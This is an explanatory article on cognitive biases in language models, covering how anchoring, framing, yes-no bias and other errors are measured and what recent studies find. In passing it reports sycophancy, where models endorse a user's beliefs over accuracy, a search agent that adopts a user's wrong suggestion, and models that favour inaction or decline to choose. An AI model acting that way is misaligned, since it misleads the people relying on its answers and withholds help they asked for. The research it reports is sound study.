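# Cognitive biases in AI systems and their effects on human reasoning

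## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a cognitive bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of logic, the rules of probability, or the principle that irrelevant wording should not change an answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in the early 1970s to describe errors that people tend to make in the same direction. In one of their experiments, each participant watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. This effect, in which estimates shift towards an irrelevant number, is called anchoring.

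Researchers now run experiments of this kind on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to answer requests. People use these models to draft text, give advice, grade work and make decisions, so it matters whether the models' answers are skewed in predictable ways and how relying on them affects people's judgement.

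### What counts as a bias

In everyday speech, "bias" often means unfair treatment of a group. Kahneman and Sibony (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, use the word more broadly for any predictable error in a particular direction, as opposed to noise, which is random scatter. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads two kilos heavy every morning, and noisy if it gives a different reading each time you step on it. Language models are noisy too, because they usually pick their words partly at random, so one odd answer is not evidence of bias.

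Noise can also be mistaken for bias. In a well-known study, 39 students estimated the yearly number of American deaths from each of 41 causes, and the researchers concluded that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Gerd Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, points out that regression toward the mean produces this pattern in noisy estimates even without bias. In a replication, predicting the true figures from the estimates, instead of the estimates from the true figures, reversed the apparent bias, so that people seemed to underestimate the rare causes.

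Bias has to be measured against a standard, while noise can be measured without one. Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein illustrate this with a shooting range in a passage from their book *Noise*, quoted in Language Log's *Noise and bias*. From the back of a target, you can see how widely the shots scatter but not how far they fell from the bull's-eye.

A gap in knowledge can also cause systematic errors that no one would want to call bias, as when a model gives the same wrong date for a battle every time. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to this definition with similar cases, some of them Kelly's own. Someone who always makes the same slip in long division is simply making a mistake. A basketball referee who calls the wrong foul in a certain situation,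 equally often against both teams, is incompetent, but it sounds odd to call him biased. Kelly accepts that his account departs from ordinary usage at the margins. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by testing whether a model treats like cases alike. They ask the same question twice, changing one irrelevant detail. Ignorance of the subject affects both answers, so its effect mostly cancels out when they are compared.

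Prejudice against social groups has its own large literature, but studies often don't separate it from cognitive bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models, does separate cognitive biases from cultural, ethnic and gender biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes stereotyping among the 30 biases for which it tested 20 models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a "social" family of biases, which it measures with ambiguous stories about people from different groups. In these stories a stereotype suggests an answer, but the correct reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. An average over a set of tests that includes social biases combines prejudice with cognitive bias, and anyone quoting it should say so.

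### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of text, much of it written by people, through the model and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that came next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including one in which somebody reasons badly.

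Post-training, the later stages of training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review, developers increasingly look to post-training for new capabilities. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to predict how much people would like any answer. The assistant then trains towards answers with high predicted approval, which often goes with accuracy but is not the same thing. This is why researchers are interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy.

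A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) describes the appeal of this as intuitive, because a system that thinks longer should decide better. Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast, intuitive judgement, so one might expect the extra thinking to remove them, but this has to be tested by experiment.

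### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

To test anchoring, Malberg and colleagues tell the model that it is a marketing manager at a telecommunications company and must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses one of eleven allocations from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, a number supplied by a program, and is otherwise identical. The researchers wrote one such template for each bias and had a model fill it in for 200 management situations, five times each, which gave them 30,000 tests.

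Their pairs for other familiar biases follow the same plan.

| Bias | Meaning | What differs between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | A choice changes when the same options come in different words, for example as gains or as losses | One gives a success rate, the other the matching failure rate |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size | The order of a sure gain and a gamble that might lose |
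| Confirmation bias | Evidence against an earlier judgement gets too little weight | Whether the model has already decided when it reads the objections |
| Escalation of commitment | Carrying on with a failing course of action | Whether the failing decision was the model's own or someone else's |
| Availability | An event seems likelier because an example comes easily to mind | Whether the prompt mentions a recent example |
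| Status quo bias | An option gains favour merely because it is the current one | Which of two options carries the "status quo" label |

Huang and colleagues also test for order bias, in which a model's preference between two products depends on which one the prompt lists first.

Kraishan took 30 of the Malberg pairs, put them to seven models, and scored the answers with this formula:

s = k × (mean under treatment − mean under control) / (n − 1)

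Here n is the number of answer options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction in which people err. Each mean is the average option number over ten repeats of a prompt, which reduces noise. Dividing by n − 1, the greatest possible distance between two options, keeps s between −1 and +1.

Suppose a model's control answers to the budget question average option 5.0, and its answers after the question about 87% average 6.6. People's answers move towards an anchor, which here is upwards, so k is +1 and s = (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = 0.16. (Kraishan's average for anchoring was about the same.) Each option is worth ten percentage points, so an irrelevant number has raised the model's average budget from 40% to 56%. The score does not account for how far away the anchor was. A shift of 16 points covers about a third of the distance to 87%, but would cover four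 fifths of the distance to an anchor of 60%.

A negative score also indicates a bias. Suppose a model rates a project more highly when told it has a 10% failure rate than when told it has a 90% success rate. People tend to do the opposite, so the model's score s is negative, but its rating still depends on the wording. Kraishan therefore analyses the size of the score separately from its sign. Averaging the signed scores can hide bias, because a model that scores +0.3 on half its items and −0.3 on the rest averages zero.

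Different studies score bias in different units, even when they use the same prompts. The most common form of Malberg and colleagues' measure divides the difference between two answers by the larger answer, so a move from option 2 to option 4 on a seven-point scale scores 0.50. The same move scores 0.33 on Kraishan's measure.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that the answers are good. A model that always allocated 0% to marketing would score zero on the anchoring test. Huang and colleagues define bias as deviation from a computable correct answer, which sounds stricter, but for judgement tasks such as anchoring they count an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own control answer.

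### Disputes over the standard

All this assumes that the changed detail is irrelevant, and Gigerenzer has long argued that psychologists are too quick to assume it. For example, a doctor can say that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. The statements are logically equivalent, and more patients agree to the operation after hearing the first. But in experiments that Gigerenzer cites, 80 to 94% of speakers chose to talk about survival when fewer patients survived without surgery than with it. A patient who responds to the wording may therefore be picking up an implicit recommendation.

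Gigerenzer makes a similar case against the most famous framing experiment, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme is described as one under which 400 will die, most prefer the gamble. Gigerenzer notes that each version states only half of the certain option's outcome. When experimenters stated both halves (200 saved and 400 not saved), the effect disappeared in several studies. Tversky and Kahneman had answered earlier versions of his critique in *On the reality of cognitive illusions* (1996), arguing that he had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence, and that people's judgements of frequency do show large and systematic biases. Their reply defends the research programme as a whole but does not settle whether any particular framing test is fair.

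The argument also applies to language models, which learn from text in which wording usually does carry information. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of prompts that begin "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". They set the same task but differ in formality and claimed authority, and a model built for dialogue could reasonably be sensitive to the difference. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) likewise does not treat susceptibility to an instruction's framing as necessarily a flaw. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to use questions with a clear correct answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) does this with simple numerical comparisons whose answer is "more", "less" or "equal". If the phrasing pushes a model towards "more" when the answer is "less", the shift is an error, whatever the phrasing might imply in conversation.

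It is more debatable whether the management tests show a bias. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see a wheel produce the number, but a manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably take it as a hint about what is normal. The availability test uses a recent example of an event as its trigger, and that example is some evidence of how often the event happens.

The loss-aversion test has a plainer problem in that it can label the choice with the higher average payoff as biased. It offers a choice between a sure gain of *a* and an even chance of winning λ*a* or losing *a*, with λ above 2. A consistent preference for the sure gain counts as bias, on the grounds that the gamble pays more on average. But the gamble's average payoff is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only when λ is above 3. At λ = 2.5, it is 0.75*a*, less than the sure gain. Even with a larger λ, a cautious person could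 reasonably choose the sure gain.

A broader doubt is whether tests from psychology work on AI systems at all. *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025), which is about racial bias, argues that researchers need to check whether a test designed for humans is valid for a chatbot, rather than assume it is. Two chatbots may score differently because of the test and not because one is more biased.

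Given these doubts, it is safest to use "bias" only to describe behaviour. A model is biased in this sense if its answers consistently shift with a feature that is irrelevant under the stated standard, or consistently differ from the answer that the standard requires. The term does not imply that the model has hunches, feelings or a conflict between intuition and reason. Kraishan says explicitly that his study measures what the models do, not why. A person and a model could get the same anchoring score for unrelated reasons, so a remedy that works on one might have no effect on the other.

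A person and a model can also score the same on a test of bias but affect decisions differently. If a thousand managers each set a budget alone, some will have recently seen a high number and others a low one, so their errors partly cancel out on average. If they all ask the same model the same leading question, the model's bias affects every budget in the same way, and averaging does not remove it. A second opinion from a colleague who consulted the same model is also a weak check. People share biases too, which is how psychologists came to find them, so the difference is one of degree. But an error in a widely used model can reach all of its users at once, many more people than a human adviser could serve.

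## Which human biases do current models show, and how strongly?

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published some of the first tests for human biases on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, in 2023. According to Kraishan's survey of earlier work, GPT-3 made several of the errors that people make. One was the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic test, people read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, and many decide that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

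Also in 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But in larger surveys, Malberg and colleagues still found bias across 20 models, and *The Bias is in the Details* reported bias-consistent answers in 18 to 57% of instances. More recent studies suggest that which biases models show, and how strongly, depends heavily on the type of question.

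### Gambles and probabilities

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each. Six were about preferences, such as how to weigh risky payoffs, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is.

One of the preference questions is a pair of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1979. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain $500. In the second, you have just received $2,000 and must choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Most people take the certain $500 in the first but gamble in the second.

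In terms of final wealth, these are the same choice. The safe option leaves you $1,500 richer in both cases, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal probability. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person who starts with wealth *w* and values total wealth according to some function *u* prefers the safe option only if

u(w + 1,500) > ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000)

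Gambling in the second case requires the opposite inequality, so no function *u* can justify both of the usual choices.

Bini and colleagues scored an answer as rational if the model chose the safe option both times and as human-like if it switched in the way most people do. They scored everything else as "other", including gambling both times, which is odd because a risk-loving person could do that without being inconsistent. Few answers to the sixteen questions were scored as "other".

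The largest models often answered the preference questions as people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. The models' answers to the belief questions were mostly rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right most of the time on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five.

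As models improved, their answers became more human-like on preference questions and more rational on belief questions. Claude 2, an older model, gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Larger models also gave more rational answers than smaller ones on belief questions, but fewer on preference questions. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the human-like preferences, but they did not test this.

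The belief results have some limits. In another task, the models looked at a chart of a random series and forecast its next values. Unusually high or low values in such a series tend to fade, but people expect them to persist for too long. The smaller models made the same error. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value about as well as they should have, but made the error when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them more about how the series worked made their one-step forecasts worse.

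All twelve models belong to the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The number of questions is also small. Asking a question 100 times shows how reliably a model gives a particular answer, but not whether it would respond similarly to other questions about the same bias. Claude 3 Opus was human-like on only one more preference question than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (four versus three).

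### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. In the first experiment, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

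Models and people differed sharply on questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate if it helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

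The models also had a yes–no bias, tending to answer "no" even when a reworded question reversed what "no" meant. Cheung and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, asking about a behaviour and then about its opposite. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models, or roughly two to seven times as large.

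*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar bias toward answering "no" in other models of that period. Replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models for the bias, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "no" might favour the word itself, the option listed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these possibilities, Huang also reversed the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

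The basic measure is the share of answers choosing a course of action when "yes" means choosing it, minus the share when "no" means choosing it. A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always says "no" scores −1. If b₁ is the score with "yes" listed first and b₂ the score with "no" listed first, then

effect of the word = (b₁ + b₂)/2

effect of position = (b₁ − b₂)/2

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, close to the score of a model that always answers "no". The wording of the options accounts for −0.70 of this score and their order for −0.21, which implies a score of −0.49 when "no" is listed first. Some of the planned answers were missing, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction. With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 had no detectable tendency to reject proposals.

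GPT-5.6 Luna's ordinary score was only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that merely reversed the question. But with neutral labels, it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, scoring +0.42 out of a maximum of +1. We can therefore no longer assume that language models lean towards "no". All the models Huang tested had some measurable bias in how they answered, but its source and direction varied.

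Forced choices may also make these models look less coherent than they are. When Huang let most of them state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify the replies, the resulting judgements agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgements did not hold up. A yes/no bias matters a lot if a company uses a model to approve or reject things, but probably matters less if someone asks an open question in a chat.

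### Anchoring, framing and four other biases

Kraishan's study used newer models than Bini's or Cheung's. It covered seven, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with 12,350 calls in total. Positive scores again mean that a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
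| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias that affected the models in the same direction as humans, and it did so in all seven. Framing affected all seven in the opposite direction from humans. When a failure rate replaced the matching success rate, their answers shifted towards the option with the failure rate by about a third of the scale.

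The 12,350 calls are mostly repeats of the same 30 test items at different settings, with only five items for each bias. Only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable after correction for testing six biases at once. Loss aversion has the largest average, but its interval includes zero, and its test can count a sensible choice as biased.

Even the framing result needs replication, because Malberg and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the items, had reported biases in the human direction. Kraishan suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including newer models, repeated sampling and the small selection of items, but could not tell which was responsible. Kraishan also suggests, but did not test, that post-training may have made models overcorrect for well-known human errors.

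Anchoring also appears to vary widely in strength between models. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to count the errors in a passage, sometimes after giving them a number. On its index of sensitivity to a number that was too low, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.07, and Gemini 3.1 scored 0.12. Despite its low sensitivity, Gemini kept undercounting errors even when the prompt gave the correct number.

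### Does longer reasoning help?

Kraishan designed the study mainly to test whether reasoning reduces bias, and found no sign that it does. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with either the same model with reasoning off or a closely related model without it. Ignoring the direction of the bias, the reasoning versions were slightly more biased in all four model families, by an average of 0.031. The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so there may be no difference.

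Kraishan also varied the limit on how much the models could think, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), but the limits didn't reliably control how much they thought. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, and found no reliable decline in bias as token use rose in any model. No condition averaged more than about 3,400 tokens, so the study didn't test the effect of much longer reasoning.

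Huang's results are more encouraging. Reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes–no score 0.70 closer to zero and Claude Opus 5's 0.28 closer. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to agree with proposals fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.22 at the highest setting tested. But the improvement was uneven. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of answer order but left the effect of the word in place.

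Studies also conflict on whether reasoning makes models less susceptible to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews three studies. In two, one of them about price negotiations, reasoning models were less susceptible. In the third, anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step. In *The Bias is in the Details*, two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

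Reasoning plausibly helps more when there is something to work out, such as a calculation or a contradiction between "yes" and "no", than when a manager asks for a marketing budget and the only number in the prompt is arbitrary. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but they give no reason to assume that a reasoning model is less biased.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Many classic test questions appear in textbooks and articles with their answers, so a model may have learned the answers without learning to avoid the errors. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, for example, includes a question about the probability that a fair coin will land tails after it has just landed heads. A correct answer of one half is weak evidence that a model would avoid the same error on other questions.

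*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that an AI decision model called Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, but answered an edited version with the same logical structure incorrectly all 500 times. Swapping the order of the answers did not change either result. This is only one model and one pair of questions, but anyone who had tested Jev on the original alone would have wrongly concluded that it was not prone to the conjunction fallacy.

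Jhang wrote many new questions and tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One set of questions was about base rates, meaning how common something is before any test result is known. Suppose that 1% of people have a condition, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the condition test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90/1,080, or about 8.3%, chance of having the condition. People often neglect the base rate and give a much higher figure, but the newest models were close to the correct answer. Because the scenarios were new, the models couldn't have memorized the specific answers, although statistics textbooks teach the method.

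The new models avoided some other human errors. People who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. When Jhang revealed an outcome and asked the models to ignore it, their estimates of its likelihood fell slightly on average. On new problems like Linda's, Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly rated the combination as less likely than the single statement, on average. Jhang also cites an experiment in which GPT-5 broke the rules of probability 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people.

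Jhang found no confirmed preference for the status quo either, but this test was easier to pass than most because the prompts stated that the "status quo" label was random and that switching cost nothing. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models favour the status quo or change, possibly because their prompts also hinted at which option was better.

For anchoring, Jhang asked factual questions and supplied numbers that were 1.5 times too high or too low. The score is

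[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

A score of 0 means the model ignored the anchors, and 1 means its estimates moved fully in step with them. If the true answer is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200, so a model that answers 330 after the first and 300 after the second scores about 0.12. When Jhang said that the anchors came from a random generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 scored low on average, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95.

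The good results on anchoring apply mostly to questions that a model can already answer, so they do not contradict Kraishan's finding that anchoring affects every model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary round that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. A model can recall the height of a mountain without using a hint, but there is no fact to recall about how much to spend on advertising.

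### When models search for themselves

People increasingly use models as agents that search for information and decide what to read. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models in this role, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out memorised answers, the study used 1,000 small, generated collections of documents about fictional people and events.

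In one experiment, an agent had to find out who directed an invented symposium. Its first search returned one document naming the right person and one naming the wrong person, and Xiao and Yu varied which document came first. In a second experiment, the agent began with a record of ten search steps that either led to a dead end or were irrelevant, and Xiao and Yu measured how often it went on to try a more promising approach. In a third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Each figure below is the harm in percentage points.

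| Model | More wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Less switching after a dead end | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

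Too many of Fable 5's responses were missing for a reliable comparison. GLM-5 scored low in the first experiment partly because it declined to choose in 89% of trials.

The order effect is large, but the set-up made it more likely. The agents had only three actions, enough for one search and two documents, so an agent that read one document for each name had little basis for choosing between them. In real search engines, the top result is often the better one, so favouring it is reasonable. When Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents in the prompt, three of which supported the right answer, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The agents also went wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials, but never gave the wrong answer after doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 trials and gave the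 wrong answer in 69% of those.

The second experiment tested the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. The dead ends made most agents less likely to change course, but whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. This suggests that the agents were following the direction of the earlier text rather than protecting their own investment.

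In the third experiment, the user's wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on three Claude models but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points. Sol erred mainly because it did not find the evidence against the suggestion. In the 66 trials where it opened such evidence, it never gave the user's answer. Keyword search may partly explain this failure, since searching for the suggested name returns documents that contain it. Xiao and Yu note that the result could reflect trust in the user or sycophancy as well as confirmation bias.

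### Forecasting real events

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as good as professional forecasters, even though models are easy to mislead and real events are surrounded by misleading headlines and numbers. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

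This is a statistical tie, so either side could in fact be better. The professionals also took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots lost to them by about 12 points. But the results are similar to those of another forecasting benchmark, whose organisers announced in 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

A model can fail bias tests and still forecast well, mainly because the two measure different things. A bias test gives the model little information besides an irrelevant detail. Such a detail has less influence on a forecast because a forecaster usually has a lot of relevant evidence, such as past frequencies and recent news. Forecasting also depends on beliefs about probability, where Bini and Jhang both found that advanced models do well. It doesn't test moral judgement or attitudes to risk, where models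 looked worse.

The bots' developers also build systems around the models that control how the bots search and how they combine several forecasts into one. Combining forecasts removes some of the random error. Tournament questions are worded fairly neutrally, whereas the designers of bias tests look for wording that will trigger a bias.

Bots that tie with professionals may still be biased, because the professionals are people and may be biased too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander makes the related point that forecasters can only be judged against each other, since a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that whether a bias needs correcting should depend partly on how well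 it works in practice.

The tournament results are good evidence that carefully built systems can make accurate predictions despite bias, but much weaker evidence about everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a house is worth more than $600,000, or whether they are right to stay in a job, has given it a number or a preferred answer and perhaps not much else. Those conditions are closer to the bias tests than to the tournament.

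## Which biases come from the text that models learn from?

People wrote most of the text that language models train on, so the models could easily pick up human errors from it. Suppose the text contains many house valuations, and people who had just seen a high asking price tended to value the house too highly. To predict those valuations well, a model has to produce higher values when the asking price is high. People are thought to make such errors because their time and memory are limited, but a model can reproduce the errors without having those limits.

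Anchoring appears in base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, reproduced Tversky and Kahneman's United Nations experiment in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number before each of 100 factual questions. In the control version, a row of X's replaced the number. Low numbers lowered the average answer of the base model Qwen2.5-7B by 11% of the range of options, and high numbers raised it by 13%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were about 4%.

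These results don't show that the models learned anchoring from people who anchor. In ordinary text, a recent number is often relevant to the next one, so a model could learn from unbiased text to rely on recent numbers, and then rely on a number from a slot machine in the same way.

### Human anchoring may have a different cause

Anchoring in people may be a sensible way to save effort. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) proposes that people start from a number that comes to mind and adjust it step by step, stopping when further adjustment is no longer worth the time.

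Suppose an estimate starts at an anchor 40 points from the correct answer, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and each point of error carries a penalty of one unit. The first four adjustments reduce the penalty by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 units. If the time each adjustment takes adds a penalty of 3 units, you should stop after three, with the estimate still 5 points too close to the anchor. If it adds 8 units, you should stop after two, which leaves an error of 10 points. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people adjust less when the penalty for time is high and more when the penalty for error is high.

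If this account is right, more time or stronger incentives to be accurate should reduce anchoring in people. The evidence is mixed when an experimenter supplies the anchor. Some experiments in Lieder's review suggest that incentives help only when people know whether to adjust up or down.

There is less reason to expect such remedies to work on a model that must reply with only a number, because it does roughly the same amount of computation whether or not the prompt asks for careful thought. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tried several remedies on two small models, using 100 questions, in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. The figures are the percentage of questions on which a model showed clear anchoring.

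| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Supplying background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Having the model set a standard, then rethink | 24.7 | 40.8 |

Differences of a few points may be noise. Still, the background knowledge made Llama more prone to anchoring and didn't help Qwen, whereas people who know more about a subject are usually less prone to it. Only the last remedy makes the model write out some reasoning before answering, and it helped only Llama.

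Anchoring may work differently in different models. Owusu and colleagues traced the internal pathways that carried the anchor's influence and found them mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

### Errors that prediction itself produces

Training a model to predict text can also cause errors that the text doesn't contain. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string of words, even on tasks where its frequency is irrelevant.

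In one test, GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. It also reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

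P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

If a model could decode perfectly, only one answer would fit the cipher text, and it wouldn't matter how common that answer was. But suppose its decoding is unreliable, and the right answer fits only 10 times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text as the right one, the model will favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1.

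Common tasks are easier for models for a similar reason. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common online than those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version, but turned the 12-place version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Tests of human biases would probably miss this problem, so McCoy and colleagues recommend starting from the task a model was trained to do.

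Reasoning models make fewer of these errors. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% versus 100%). But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. That model is two years old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by using a program to decode the cipher.

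### Biases that grow after pretraining

Other biases are weak or absent in base models and appear after tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three:

- The **decoy effect** occurs when an inferior option makes a similar one more attractive. Given a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60, more people choose the $350 phone if there is also a $438 phone rated 60.
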